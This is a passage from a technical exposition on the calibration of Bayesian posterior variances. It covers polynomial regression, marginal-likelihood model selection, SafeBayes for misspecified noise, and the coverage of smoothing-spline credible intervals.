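This is a weighted average of 1 and w*²/t², the squared coefficient divided by its expected value under the prior. The average equals 1 when w* = ±t, which is why the cubic model matches exactly. It equals L for a superfluous coefficient, where w* = 0, so even a model made up entirely of superfluous terms has a ratio no lower than L. L approaches 1 as the amount of data grows. If a coefficient is omitted, the ratio has no upper limit, as with the line fitted to the parabola.

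| Observations | Degree 1, noise variance 1 | Degree 9, noise variance 1 | Degree 1, noise variance 25 | Degree 9, noise variance 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 27 | 0.98 | 3 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 102 | 0.99 | 6 | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 1,002 | 1.00 | 42 | 0.99 |

Each superfluous term adds L²s²/n to the prediction error, but the posterior variance includes slightly more than that for each one, so it covers the added error. It includes nothing for the error caused by the two terms missing from the straight line. If the only concern is that the variance should not be far too small, it is safer to include too many terms than too few, at least when their number is fixed and the noise variance is right.

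Even for the cubic model, the posterior variance matches the squared error only on average over the inputs. With noise variance 25, shrinkage halves all four of the model's coefficients. At the right-hand end of the range, all four polynomials are positive, so the four biases add up and the squared error is 2.4 times the posterior variance. At the left-hand end, the polynomials alternate in sign, so the biases nearly cancel and the squared error is 0.5 times the posterior variance.

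### A wrong prior scale at the right degree

The match at degree 3 also depends on the prior variance being 1, the square of each true coefficient. If the prior variance is 0.01 instead, with noise variance 1 and 25 observations, L drops from 0.96 to 0.2, so the model shrinks each estimated coefficient by four fifths. The predicted error is then 0.032 and the true error is 2.57, about 80 times larger. Although the degree 3 model contains the target, with this prior it is less accurate and worse calibrated than the straight line with a sensible prior.

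As in the one-weight example, the mismatch shrinks with more data, but slowly. At a thousand observations the ratio is still about 10, and at a hundred thousand it is 1.1.

A prior that is too wide hardly affects the ratio. With t² = 100 and noise variance 25, the cubic model has a predicted error of 3.96 and a true error of 3.92. However, the true error has nearly doubled because the prior no longer helps suppress the noise. At degree 9, the same prior gives a predicted error of 9.9 and a true error of 9.8. The variance is almost exactly right, but the model does far worse than predicting zero everywhere, which gives an error of 4.

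### Letting the data choose

In practice nobody knows the right degree or prior scale. A standard Bayesian way to choose them is to maximise the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data under a model, averaged over the model's prior. MacKay, in *Bayesian Interpolation* (1992), calls this the evidence and explains why it does not automatically favour the most flexible model. A flexible model can produce many different datasets, so it must assign a low probability to each. For a model with one coefficient, the evidence is roughly the likelihood at the best fit multiplied by an "Occam factor", the width of the posterior divided by the width of the prior. This factor lowers the evidence most when the prior allows a wide range of values and the data confine the coefficient to a narrow one.

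For the orthonormal polynomials the trade-off is exact. Adding one coefficient changes the logarithm of the evidence by

½[Lnŵ²/s² − log(1 + nt²/s²)].

The first term is the gain in fit and the second is the penalty. With noise variance 1, a coefficient of size 1 raises the log evidence by 10.9 on average, and an unnecessary coefficient lowers it by 1.1. The log evidence is therefore 21.7 lower for the straight line than for the cubic, but only 6.9 lower for the degree 9 polynomial.

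MacKay found the same lopsided shape when fitting Legendre polynomials to 37 noisy points. The evidence rose steeply while the polynomials were too simple and declined gently once they were too complex, because misfit lowers the log evidence in proportion to the number of observations, while an extra coefficient lowers it only in proportion to the logarithm of that number. *Variable Fusion and Selection via a Spike-and-Slab Approach with Nonlocal Priors* (2026) proves a similar result for averages over regression models whose priors vanish at zero. As the sample size grows, the contribution of models that lack a needed term shrinks exponentially, while the contribution of models with unneeded terms shrinks only as a power of the sample size.

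With plenty of data, then, choosing the degree by the evidence usually avoids the more harmful of the two mistakes. It is much less reliable when the noise variance is 25. A needed coefficient then raises the log evidence by 0.15 on average and an unnecessary one lowers it by 0.10, and both amounts are small compared with the variation between datasets. The straight line has higher evidence than the cubic in about 46% of datasets. An analyst who chooses the line in those cases reports a variance of 1, but the average squared error is 3.

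The evidence can also set the prior scale. MacKay's general condition for the maximum is that the sum of the squared posterior means, divided by t², equals the effective number of parameters, which is the sum of the L's. In this example it reduces to

t² = (average of ŵ²) − s²/n,

or zero if the right side is negative. For the cubic model this averages 1, the correct value. For degree 9 it averages 0.4, because only four of the ten coefficients are nonzero. With t² = 0.4 and noise variance 25, the degree-9 model has a predicted and a true error of 2.86, compared with 5 and 3.5 before. Choosing the scale this way has both improved the prediction and restored the average match.

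The match arises because two errors cancel. The true error is 2.1 times the variance for the four real coefficients and 0.29 times the variance for the six superfluous ones. The true coefficients are four ones and six zeros, which do not look like ten draws from any Gaussian, so the tuned prior is a compromise between the two groups. *Parametric Mean-Field empirical Bayes in high-dimensional linear regression* (2026) studies the general case, in which the likelihood is correct but the true coefficients come from a distribution outside the assumed family of priors. The estimated prior settings are still asymptotically normal, much like maximum-likelihood estimates in a wrong model.

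Tuning can also fail outright. With noise variance 25, the right side of the formula is negative in about 28% of datasets for the degree-9 model. The evidence is then highest at t² = 0, so the model predicts zero everywhere with a posterior variance of zero, while the squared error is 4. MacKay treats using the single best value as an approximation to averaging over all plausible prior scales, valid only when the evidence has a strong peak. The evidence does have a strong peak when the noise variance is 1, and the estimate of t² is then usually within 0.1 of 0.4.

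Tuning the prior scale does not help the straight-line model. The two coefficients the model includes have size 1, so t² stays near 1, and the two it omits have no prior to adjust.

### When evidence and test error disagree

The evidence only ranks the models being compared. Suppose an analyst compares degrees 0, 1 and 2, with noise variance 1. The evidence favors degree 2, typically by about 50,000 to one over degree 1, yet the degree 2 model's squared error is 1.12 and its posterior variance is 0.12. *Robust model selection using likelihood as data* (2026) makes the more general point that a model's high posterior probability may only mean that the alternatives are worse.

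MacKay suggests noticing this by comparing the evidence with the error on held-out data. The two gave similar rankings of his spline models, but he lists five reasons why their rankings might differ. The test error is noisy, and the model with the most evidence will sometimes be the wrong one by chance. Two models with identical predictions can differ in evidence if one was more complex before the data were taken into account. The evidence depends on the whole posterior, whereas the test error is measured only for its most probable member. The fifth reason, which MacKay finds the most interesting, is that all the models may be poor.

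In this last case, MacKay argues against simply switching to test error as the criterion. He treats a disagreement as information about the assumptions, which a modeller should use to look for models that make the data more probable. His example is image deconvolution, the recovery of a sharp image from a blurred one. When researchers used the evidence to set the prior's strength, the results were visibly bad, which exposed a poor prior and led them to find better ones.

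In *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets*, MacKay reports an extremely good correlation between evidence and test error across neural networks of varying complexity. The correlation became much poorer when he forced all the weights to have the same prior scale, which did not suit the problem.

The argument is useful as a prompt to check the model, but it is less specific as a diagnosis because four of the five reasons do not require a wrong model class. In the cubic example with noise variance 1, raising the prior variance from 1 to 10,000 lowers the log evidence by about 16, which reduces the evidence by a factor of more than ten million, but the true error rises only from 0.154 to 0.160. Across a set of cubic models with different wide priors, the evidence would vary greatly and the test error very little, even though every model contains the target.

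### The marginal likelihood as a guide to prediction

Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, turn this kind of mismatch into a general criticism. The evidence measures how probable the data were under the prior, but someone choosing a model for prediction wants to know how well the posterior will predict new data. They write the log evidence as a sum, in which each term scores the prediction of one observation from those before it:

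log p(D) = Σ log p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁).

The early terms score predictions made from almost no data. They count as much as the late ones, although they are weak evidence of how the model will predict once it is fitted to the whole dataset.

Their main regression example is similar to the polynomial one. The target is a sum of sines and cosines up to order 9, and the typical size of the coefficients falls as 1/d², where d is the order. They fitted models of order 3 and order 9, both with prior variance 1 on every coefficient. With 100 observations, the log evidence was 53.8 for order 3 and 28.9 for order 9, although order 9 fitted the true function much better. The larger model predicted the next observation better from about 50 observations on, but its log evidence, which adds up the scores of all its predictions, did not catch up until 297. Between those points, an analyst who selects the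 model with the higher evidence chooses the one with missing terms, and models of that kind have too small a variance.

The trouble came from the prior, under which high-order coefficients had a typical size of 1, while the true ones were around 0.01 to 0.06. When Lotfi and colleagues gave the order-9 model a prior that shrinks as 1/d², the evidence favored it, although the two versions fit nearly identically after 50 observations. MacKay had anticipated this in part. He proves that the true model has a higher expected log evidence than any other fixed model, provided its parameters are drawn from its prior, and notes that untypical parameters can cause a transient bias against the true model. The example shows that this bias can last for several hundred observations in a problem with eighteen coefficients.

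They also object to MacKay's advice to keep searching for models with more evidence, because a wide enough search can overfit the evidence itself. They used a small neural network as the prior mean of a Gaussian process and trained it by maximising the marginal likelihood. The network fitted the training points, but the predictions beyond them were poor and overconfident. MacKay's paper describes an extreme case, the "Sure Thing" hypothesis, which predicts exactly the dataset that occurred and so has enormous evidence. He answers that there are vastly many such hypotheses, so each should get a tiny prior probability. This is correct in principle, but a modeller who tunes thousands of settings by gradient ascent on the evidence assigns no such probabilities.

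As a partial remedy, Lotfi and colleagues drop the early terms of the sum and keep only the predictions of later observations given the first ones. When conditioned on 85 of the 100 observations, this conditional marginal likelihood favoured the order-9 model. They acknowledge that a wide search can still overfit, since it fits the observations that the score uses.

Fong and Holmes had already shown, in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation* (2020), that the log evidence equals cross-validation averaged over every possible size of held-out set, including the one that leaves no data for training. So the evidence measures predictive performance across all amounts of training data, not just the amount the user has.

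Kirsch (2023), in *Bayesian Model Selection*, replies to Lotfi and colleagues by separating two reasons for a low score: a wrong model class and prior-data conflict, in which the prior makes the observed data improbable. With little data, they can rank models in opposite orders. The polynomials in this section are an example. The straight line is misspecified, while the cubic's only problem is prior-data conflict. With noise variance 1 and 25 observations, the line with prior variance 1 has on average about 45 times the evidence of the cubic with prior variance a million, even though the line's squared error is 2.08 and the cubic's is 0.16.

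Conditioning on the first dozen observations would reverse that result, but Kirsch objects that this is not guaranteed in general. If the conflict still affects predictions after the cut-off, the model that ends up predicting worse can also get the better conditional score. The scores agree in the limit of unlimited data, but Kirsch warns that an amount of data that counts as "low" in this sense can still be large.

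More recently, Riha, Lindgren and colleagues (2026), in *To select or not to select*, recommend avoiding the choice of degree by using a large model with a prior that still implies sensible predictions as terms are added. They find that the need to select a simpler model can depend on the prior, and that selection can harm prediction. When selection helps, they argue, the cause may be a prior that puts too much weight on implausible predictions.

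In the polynomial example, a prior variance of 1 per coefficient breaks this rule. It implies that the function has a mean square of 4 at degree 3, 10 at degree 9, and 25 at degree 24, the highest degree that 25 inputs allow. With noise variance 25, the degree-24 model has a true error of 7.25 and a predicted error of 12.5. If the modeller divides a total prior variance of 4 equally among the 25 coefficients, the true and predicted errors both average 3.45. This is worse than the cubic's 2 but slightly better than the 3.5 of the degree-9 model with its original prior. The modeller needs to know roughly how large the function is, which is often easier to judge than its degree.

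## Averaging over polynomials when the noise is uneven

In the previous section, unnecessary terms did little harm to the match between error and variance, and with enough data the evidence usually excluded them. Both results depended on a correct noise variance. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2017) shows that both results can fail badly when only the noise assumption is wrong.

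The simplest target function is zero everywhere. A fair coin toss determines how each observation is generated. On heads, the input is drawn between −1 and 1, and the output is the target plus Gaussian noise of variance s². On tails, the input and output are both zero. The model averages over polynomials of degree 0 to 50, so it contains the target, but it assumes the same noise variance at every input. The best single value for that variance is s²/2, the average of s² on heads and zero on tails.

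Adding the exact points makes the fit worse, even though they lie on the true function. With a hundred observations, the posterior mean swings well away from zero, while a posterior trained only on the fifty or so noisy points stays close to it.

The main experiments use independent Gaussian inputs instead of polynomial terms, with essentially the same results. The target is 0.1 times the sum of the first four inputs, the noise variance is 1/20, and at the exact points every input is zero. Model p uses the first p inputs, for p from 0 to 50. Its prior weight is proportional to 1/[(p + 2)(log(p + 2))²], which favours small models. The coefficients have Gaussian priors with mean 0 and the same variance as the noise. *Better predictions when models are wrong or underspecified* (van Ommen, 2015) centres the prior for the noise variance on the information in a small imaginary sample with variance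 1/40. In a control experiment, every point has noise with variance 1/40.

In the control, standard Bayesian averaging predicts well and finds the four-input model. With uneven noise, the posterior moves to larger and larger models until there are about a hundred observations. Up to that point, the squared error on new observations averages about three times its lowest possible value of 1/40 (Grünwald and van Ommen 2014, a longer report under the same title). Predicting zero everywhere would give only 1.8 times that value.

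The posterior eventually recovers, but it does so later with 100 candidate inputs than with 50. In the control, the extra inputs make almost no difference. Grünwald and van Ommen infer that with unlimited inputs the posterior would never recover, though they have not proved it. The theorems that guarantee the posterior concentrates on the best model in the class need conditions that an unlimited collection of models can violate.

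### How exact points favour large models

A simplified calculation shows why the large models win. Let the target be zero and ignore the intercept. The log evidence for a model with p coefficients, minus that for a model with none, is

(1 + n/2) log(B₀/B_p) − ½ log det(I + XXᵀ),

where X holds the p inputs of every observation and B_p = 1/40 + ½yᵀ(I + XXᵀ)⁻¹y measures the remaining misfit. As with the orthonormal polynomials, the first term is the gain in fit and the second is the penalty.

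An exact point adds a row of zeros to X and a zero to y, so it changes neither the misfit nor the penalty. But it still adds one to n, and n multiplies the gain.

| Observations | Coefficients | Gain, uneven noise | Penalty, uneven noise | Gain, even noise | Penalty, even noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 68 | 46 | 47 | 80 |
| 100 | 50 | 97 | 80 | 33 | 108 |
| 200 | 50 | 67 | 108 | 28 | 129 |
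| 200 | 100 | 229 | 190 | 68 | 250 |

With 50 observations, half of them exact, the large model's log evidence is about 22 higher than the empty model's, a gain of 68 minus a penalty of 46. The prior on model size favours the empty model by a factor of about 850, but that offsets only 6.7 of the 22. Without the 25 exact points, the gain would be 35 and the penalty would still be 46, so the empty model would have the higher posterior probability.

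The exact points are strong evidence that the noise is small. The model has only one noise variance, so a small value fits the data only if the polynomial also fits the scatter of the other points, which takes many coefficients.

### One model with fifty coefficients

In a second experiment, Grünwald and van Ommen use Bayesian ridge regression, a linear model that shrinks its coefficients towards zero, and always include all 50 inputs. Standard Bayes again predicts badly and is overconfident at first, then slowly recovers.

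The predictions are poor mainly because the prior is too wide, not because the noise is uneven. With a noise variance of 1/40, the prior implies a function with a mean square of 1.25, about thirty times the true value at the noisy inputs. The posterior mean of the coefficients, (I + XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, does not contain the noise variance, and the exact points directly affect only the intercept, so the predictions are nearly the same as those from the noisy points alone. Grünwald and van Ommen blame a wide prior for a similar result in their control, where standard ridge regression also predicted worse than their repaired version.

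What the uneven noise does damage is the variance. They measure this with a self-confidence ratio,

mean of (y − m(x))² / mean of the predictive variance at x,

where both means are over new observations. This is the ratio of averages from the first section, with the noise included in both parts. Their graphs show how it changes with sample size. For their ridge priors and a zero target, one can calculate it approximately.

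| Observations | Squared error relative to lowest possible, uneven noise | Self-confidence ratio, uneven noise | Squared error relative to lowest possible, even noise | Self-confidence ratio, even noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 4.1 | 6.2 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 200 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The relative squared error is the same with 100 unevenly noisy observations as with 50 evenly noisy ones, because half of the 100 points carry no information about the slopes. But the self-confidence ratio is twice as high, 6.2 instead of 3.1. At that sample size, the average predictive variance is about two thirds of the lowest possible squared error.

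With unlimited data, the self-confidence ratio approaches 1 even though two errors remain. At the noisy inputs, the squared error against the target function is still about twice the posterior variance, because the model assumes a noise variance of s²/2 when the true variance is s². At the exact points, the model predicts noise of variance s²/2 when there is none.

### Good log scores from bad predictions

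The large models are puzzling in view of a theorem by the statistician Andrew Barron. Suppose a Bayesian model predicts each observation from the earlier ones, and its log score is the log of the probability density that it gave to each outcome. Barron's result implies that the average log score is nearly as good as that of the best single member of the model class, or better, even when the class is wrong. For a single member with noise variance σ², the expected log score is

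−(mean squared error)/(2σ²) − ½ log(2πσ²),

so a member whose log score is close to the best must also have a squared error close to the best. How, then, can the squared error be three times too large?

The formula does not apply to a Bayesian prediction, because the prediction is a mixture of many members. In the ridge model with 50 observations, the estimated noise variance is about 0.04s². At the exact points, the plausible functions nearly agree, so the predictive variance is also about 0.04s², and the log score is 1.28 better than that of the best single member, whose noise variance is s²/2. At the noisy points, the plausible functions disagree widely, which raises the predictive variance to about 1.04s². The log score there is therefore only 0.26 worse, even though the posterior mean is far from the target. Averaged over both kinds of point, the mixture's log score is better by 0.51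 per observation, but its squared error is 1.9 times the lowest possible.

Grünwald and van Ommen call it hypercompression when a mixture has a better log score than its best single member, because a better log score corresponds to a shorter encoding of the data. In one run of the averaging experiment, the mixture's total log score exceeded the best single member's by more than 30 after about 90 observations. If the model and prior were right, the probability of such a lead over the true member would be below e⁻³⁰, or about one in ten trillion. Such a lead is a clear sign of misspecification, although in practice nobody knows which member is best.

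Hypercompression is possible because the model class is not convex, meaning that a mixture of its members need not be a member. If the class were convex, no mixture could have a better expected log score than the best member. The members are probability distributions, so a mixture can fall outside the class even when its mean is a straight line. For example, an equal mixture of the lines y = x and y = −x, each with noise variance σ², has mean zero everywhere, but its variance is σ² + x², which no member can have. Here uncertainty about the slope produces uneven noise. In the experiment, uncertainty about dozens of superfluous coefficients does the same, which improves the log score because the true noise is also uneven.

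### Raising the likelihood to a power

The proposed repair is to raise the likelihood to a power w below 1, as mentioned for the straight line. Grünwald and van Ommen call w the learning rate. In the calculation with 50 observations and 50 coefficients, lowering w from 1 to 0.4 reduces the gain from 68 to 20 but the penalty only from 46 to 35, so the empty model is preferred. They also justify the repair more generally. For small enough w, the tempered posterior is identical to the ordinary posterior of a different model that does contain the true distribution, so the usual convergence results apply.

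Choosing w is difficult. Maximising the evidence does not work, because the evidence is the total log score of the mixture. Hypercompression inflates this score, so the chosen w tends to be close to 1. The SafeBayes method instead tries 25 values of w between 1 and 1/256. For each value, it goes through the data in order, computes the tempered posterior from the earlier observations, and scores the next observation by the average log score of single members drawn from that posterior, rather than the log score of the mixture. It then selects the w with the best total.

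A single member's predictions do not benefit from disagreement among members, as the mixture's do. In the ridge example, a typical member combines a noise variance of 0.04s² with a function far from the target. Its log score at a noisy input is about 35 worse than the best member's, while the mixture's is only 0.26 worse.

On most runs of the averaging experiment, SafeBayes chose a w near 0.4. It settled quickly on the four-input model, and its squared error after 2n observations was about the same as its error after n in the control, as expected when half of the points are uninformative. In the control, SafeBayes did slightly worse than standard Bayes. A second version, which scores the single member at the posterior mean of the parameters, usually predicts somewhat better but is underconfident, whereas the first version is highly reliable.

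SafeBayes requires computing a new posterior for every observation and every candidate w. The chosen w depends on the order of the data, even when that order is arbitrary. A smaller w also slows learning by a factor of roughly 1/w. Users who care only about log scores don't need SafeBayes, since standard Bayes already scores well.

Grünwald and van Ommen also tried alternatives that need less computation. Choosing w by leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each observation from all the others, worked for squared error when they scored the predictions by squared error, but failed badly when they used the log score of the mixture. Choosing the number of inputs by cross-validation, AIC or BIC did clearly worse than SafeBayes below 150 observations. A wider prior on the coefficients in large models worked well when half of the points were exact, but when three quarters were exact, standard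 Bayes failed again, with errors about twenty times larger than before.

### Modelling the noise instead

An analyst who plotted these data could spot the exact points and give them their own noise variance. The posterior trained on the noisy points alone did well, which suggests that this would work. Grünwald and van Ommen agree that one would probably choose a different model here, but argue that the same problem may occur in real data in a form that is harder to see. They add that people often use models they know to be wrong because some member of the class predicts well enough. SafeBayes is meant to find that member without requiring a better model.

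Their variations give this reply some support. Standard Bayes failed in the same way, but less severely, when they gave the easy points a little scatter, with inputs and noise a fifth of the usual size, and when only a quarter of the points were exact.

The evidence from real data is mixed. In an early test of a related method, standard Bayes did somewhat better on most of several datasets, although the related method also performed poorly in the artificial example. Grünwald and van Ommen later cite experiments by Rianne de Heide in which SafeBayes substantially outperformed standard Bayes on daily temperatures in Seattle and air pollution in London. Both datasets appear to have uneven noise, so a model with varying noise variance is a natural alternative there too.

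Modelling the noise has another advantage, because no single power makes every variance right here, just as none did for the line fitted to the parabola. With plenty of data and the correct four inputs, the variances are right at w = 0.5 for the slopes and w = 1 for the intercept. Other methods choose the power for other purposes. Holmes and Walker (2017) match the information gained from the data to the amount expected if the model were right, while Syring and Martin, in *Calibrating general posterior credible regions*, aim for regions that contain the best parameter value at the stated rate.

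## Smoothing splines

Tuning the prior scale of the degree-9 polynomial made its average variance match its average error, even though its coefficients did not look like draws from any Gaussian. Smoothing splines, a standard method for fitting a curve of unknown shape, behave similarly. Statisticians have worked out in some detail when the splines' variance is reliable.

A cubic smoothing spline is the function f that minimises

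(1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + λ ∫ f″(x)² dx.

The sum measures the misfit to the data. The integral is a roughness penalty, which is zero for a straight line and large for a curve that bends sharply. λ sets the penalty's weight. With λ near zero the curve passes through every observation, and with a very large λ it becomes the least-squares line. For values in between, the curve consists of cubic polynomials that join smoothly at the data points.

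The smoothing spline is also the posterior mean of a Gaussian process. Gu and Wahba give the prior for a general family of splines. For the cubic spline, the prior is a straight line plus √b times the integral of a Brownian motion, which is the continuous version of a random walk. The line's intercept and slope have a flat prior. The penalty λ equals σ²/(nb), where b is the prior scale, so a strong penalty corresponds to a narrow prior. The posterior variance at xᵢ is σ²aᵢᵢ, where aᵢᵢ is the i-th diagonal entry of the matrix A that turns the outputs into fitted values.

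This prior describes smooth curves poorly. The slope of every draw varies like a Brownian motion, so the draws have no second derivative and their roughness penalty is infinite. The set of all functions with a finite penalty, which includes sine waves, has prior probability zero. The variance is guaranteed to equal the expected squared error for targets drawn from the prior, so the guarantee does not apply to these functions.

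### Choosing the penalty from the data

Many users choose λ by generalized cross-validation (GCV). For a spline, ordinary leave-one-out cross-validation needs no refitting, because the error in predicting observation i from the others is its residual rᵢ divided by 1 − aᵢᵢ. GCV replaces each aᵢᵢ by their average, which gives the score

GCV(λ) = (1/n) Σ rᵢ² / (1 − d/n)²,

where d = Σ aᵢᵢ is the effective number of parameters. The user picks the λ with the lowest score. The score estimates the mean squared error on new observations at the same inputs, so with enough data the chosen λ is usually close to the one that minimises the true error. Wahba and Wang (1995) describe an exception, in which GCV picks far too small a λ and the curve follows the noise. The chance of this is small and shrinks exponentially with the sample size.

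### Wahba's intervals

In 1983 the statistician Grace Wahba proposed drawing these intervals around the tuned spline:

m(xᵢ) ± 1.96 σ̂ √aᵢᵢ, with σ̂² = Σ rᵢ² / (n − d).

In simulations with known, fixed curves that were smoother than draws from the prior, about 95% of the intervals at the data points contained the true value. Wahba conjectured that this happens because the average posterior variance at the data points is close to the expected average squared error. Gu and Wahba call the coverage an "across-the-function" property because it refers to the share of points covered along one curve.

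That share varies a lot between datasets, because errors at neighbouring points are similar. In five simulated examples from Wahba's (2016) lecture *Bayesian Confidence Intervals*, the intervals covered 91, 91, 87, 100 and 100 of a hundred points. The three low counts came from the datasets in which the estimated noise level σ̂ was 7% to 13% too low.

### Why the average comes out right

Nychka (1990), in *The Average Posterior Variance of a Smoothing Spline and a Consistent Estimate*, proved the conjecture up to a constant factor. The average of Wahba's variances converges to a quantity proportional to the expected average squared error. The proof relates the average variance to an error estimate based on GCV, and some algebra with the two definitions above shows how close they are:

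GCV(λ) − σ̂² = σ̂²(d/n) / (1 − d/n).

When d is small compared with n, the right side is approximately σ̂²d/n, the average posterior variance. The left side estimates the squared error against the target by subtracting an estimate of the noise variance from an estimate of the squared error on new observations. The Bayesian formula therefore gives nearly the same number as cross-validation, which needs no prior.

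This equation holds for every λ, but the left side estimates the error well only if σ̂² is close to the true noise variance. When λ is too large, the misfit inflates σ̂², as it did for the straight line. The match therefore depends on tuning λ, a condition that Wahba's lecture marks as important.

The constant of proportionality comes from following the bias and the sampling variance separately. With evenly spaced inputs, and leaving aside the ends of the range, the spline multiplies each wave of frequency ω in the data by approximately

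L = 1/(1 + λω⁴).

As with the orthonormal polynomials, the posterior variance is proportional to the sum of the L's, and the sampling variance to the sum of their squares. With many effective parameters, the sum of the squares is three quarters of the sum. If V is the average posterior variance, the average sampling variance is therefore ¾V. The remaining ¼V is the average squared bias expected under the prior.

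For a target with several continuous derivatives, the squared bias grows as λ², while the sampling variance falls as λ^(−1/4). At the λ that minimises their sum, a slight increase in λ raises the one by as much as it lowers the other. This requires

2 × squared bias = ¼ × sampling variance,

so the squared bias is one eighth of the sampling variance, and

average squared error = ¾V × (1 + ⅛) = (27/32)V ≈ 0.84V.

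A wigglier target leads to a smaller λ and a larger V, but the balance between bias and variance at the best λ does not depend on the target's size or shape.

For cubic splines, Wahba gives a range of 27/32 to 1 for the constant. The upper end applies to targets as rough as draws from the prior. Their squared bias grows only as λ^(3/4), and at the best λ it equals the full allowance for bias. If the penalty is on the m-th derivative instead of the second, the lower end becomes (1 + 1/(4m))(1 − 1/(2m)).

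Coverage also depends on the distribution of the errors. The error at a randomly chosen data point is the bias there plus a Gaussian error from the noise. The biases average zero over the points, and for a smooth target they account for only a ninth of the mean squared error, so the total error is usually close to normal. When its variance is 0.84V, a nominal 95% interval based on V covers the truth about 97% of the time.

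### Peaks and flat stretches

With evenly spaced inputs, the posterior variance is nearly constant except near the ends, but the bias is large wherever the curve bends sharply. The variance can therefore match the squared error on average and still be far too small at a few inputs.

When the true curve is smooth except for one kink, where its slope jumps, the tuned spline's squared error in large samples averages V over the whole curve, the same as for a curve drawn from the prior. Away from the kink, there is hardly any bias, and the squared error is 0.75 times the variance V. At the kink, the same approximation gives a squared bias of d times V, where d is the effective number of parameters. With d = 12, the squared error at the kink is about 13 times the variance, and a nominal 95% interval contains the true value in only about 4% of datasets. But coverage is below 90% on only about 4%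 of the range, and it averages 95% over the whole curve.

More data make the affected strip narrower and the mismatch inside it worse, because d increases. Gu and Wahba therefore warn that coverage tends to be too low at sharp peaks and kinks and too high where the curve is smooth. They still consider the intervals useful for judging overall accuracy, since intervals that cover about 95% of the points more or less "graze" the true curve. But that 95% is an average over all the points, so it does not apply to an interval that a reader looks up because it is at a peak.

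### Several curves at once

The same intervals are commonly used for generalized additive models, which predict an output from a sum of smooth curves, one for each input variable. Marra and Wood (2012) tested these intervals on simulated data in *Coverage Properties of Confidence Intervals for Generalized Additive Model Components*. Coverage averaged across each curve was close to the nominal level, except when the true curve was nearly a straight line.

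The exception occurs because the software forces each curve to average zero over the data. The constraint is needed because adding a constant to one curve and subtracting it from another leaves the predictions unchanged. If the true curve is nearly straight, the chosen penalty is often so large that the fitted curve is exactly a line. A line that averages zero over the data must pass through zero at the mean of its input, whatever its slope. The interval there has no width, so the true value falls outside it if the true curve bends even slightly.

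As a remedy, Marra and Wood compute the interval for the curve plus the model's overall level, instead of for the constrained curve alone. Uncertainty about the level gives the interval some width everywhere. They also extend Nychka's argument to these models and conclude that coverage should be close to nominal as long as the fit does not oversmooth heavily, because the bias is then a small enough part of the error.

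### Why coverage can fail when the average is right

Other results, on credible balls, look much less favourable. A credible ball contains all functions whose mean squared distance from the posterior mean is below some limit, set so that the ball has, say, 95% posterior probability. Cox (1993), in *An Analysis of Bayesian Inference for Nonparametric Regression*, proves that even if the target is drawn from the prior, the probability that the ball contains it will almost surely come arbitrarily close to zero at infinitely many sample sizes.

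Freedman (1999), in *On the Bernstein–von Mises Theorem with Infinite-Dimensional Parameters*, derives a similar result in a simpler model, an infinite list of coefficients with independent Gaussian priors and independent noise. For prior variances that fall like those of the cubic spline, Freedman's formulas imply, approximately,

mean squared error = V × [1 + √(1.5/d) × (0.23U + 0.97W)].

Here W is random noise with variance 1. U comes from the bias and depends only on the target and the sample size. Across draws from the prior, U has mean 0 and variance 1, but for almost any single draw it takes arbitrarily large positive and negative values as the sample size grows.

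This is consistent with Nychka's average because the factor √(1.5/d) shrinks as d grows. The mean squared error therefore approaches V in relative terms, and an average error-to-variance ratio would show almost no mismatch. But the squared radius of the ball also approaches V in relative terms. A 95% ball extends to a mean squared distance of only 1.16V with 150 effective parameters, and 1.05V with 1,500. A target with an error-to-variance ratio of 1.2 almost never lies inside the second ball, although the variance is right to within 20%.

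The failure is also mild for typical draws. The ball covers the target in about 89% of datasets when U is 2 and in about 98% when U is −2. Coverage would drop to 5% only if U reached about 14, and U grows so slowly that a typical draw would first reach 14 at a sample size whose logarithm has more than forty digits. Cox also notes that coverage tends to exceed the nominal level.

The theorems still show that a large sample does not make the prior irrelevant. With a fixed, finite number of coefficients, the bias eventually becomes negligible compared with the random error. With infinitely many coefficients, the two remain of the same order, as Cox explains in a 1986 version of the paper. Freedman advises anyone who wants a particular coverage in such a problem to calculate it instead of assuming that the posterior provides it.

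Cox's prior has a fixed scale, while Wahba's method estimates the scale from the data. The 1986 version does not settle whether tuning the scale would avoid the failure, but the calculation above suggests that it does for a fixed smooth target. The ratio approaches 0.84, which is below 1, so the ball eventually contains the target in nearly every dataset.

### Priors that are too smooth or too rough

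Knapik, van der Vaart and van Zanten (2011), in *Bayesian inverse problems with Gaussian priors*, study fixed targets and priors with a fixed smoothness. If the prior is smoother than the target (oversmoothing), the coverage of the credible sets can be zero. If it is rougher (undersmoothing), the coverage tends to 1, and the sets are still of the right order of magnitude.

The ratio of squared error to variance explains both results. With many effective parameters, the ball's squared radius is barely larger than V, so the ball nearly always contains the target if the ratio converges to a limit below 1 and almost never does if the limit is above 1. The large-sample ratios for cubic splines are as follows.

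| Target | Best penalty, which GCV approaches | Scale chosen by marginal likelihood | Fixed prior scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth curve | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Curve with a kink | 1 | 1 | A constant that depends on the scale |
| Step | 1.5 | 3 | Grows as √n |

For a smooth curve, a fixed scale undersmooths. The bias becomes negligible, so the quarter of V that accounts for bias under the prior is excess. For a step, a fixed scale oversmooths more and more as data accumulate. Tuning enlarges b, which stops the oversmoothing from growing, but the spline remains overconfident. The marginal likelihood does worse than GCV here because a step is not a typical draw from the prior at any scale.

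Undersmoothing on purpose would keep the variance from being too small. However, Szabó, van der Vaart and van Zanten (2015) point out in *Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets* that it makes the predictions less accurate, and that choosing a prior rougher than the target requires knowing the target's true smoothness. They therefore study the common practice of estimating the smoothness from the data. In their model, the i-th coefficient has prior variance i^(−1−2α), and they choose α by maximizing the marginal likelihood.

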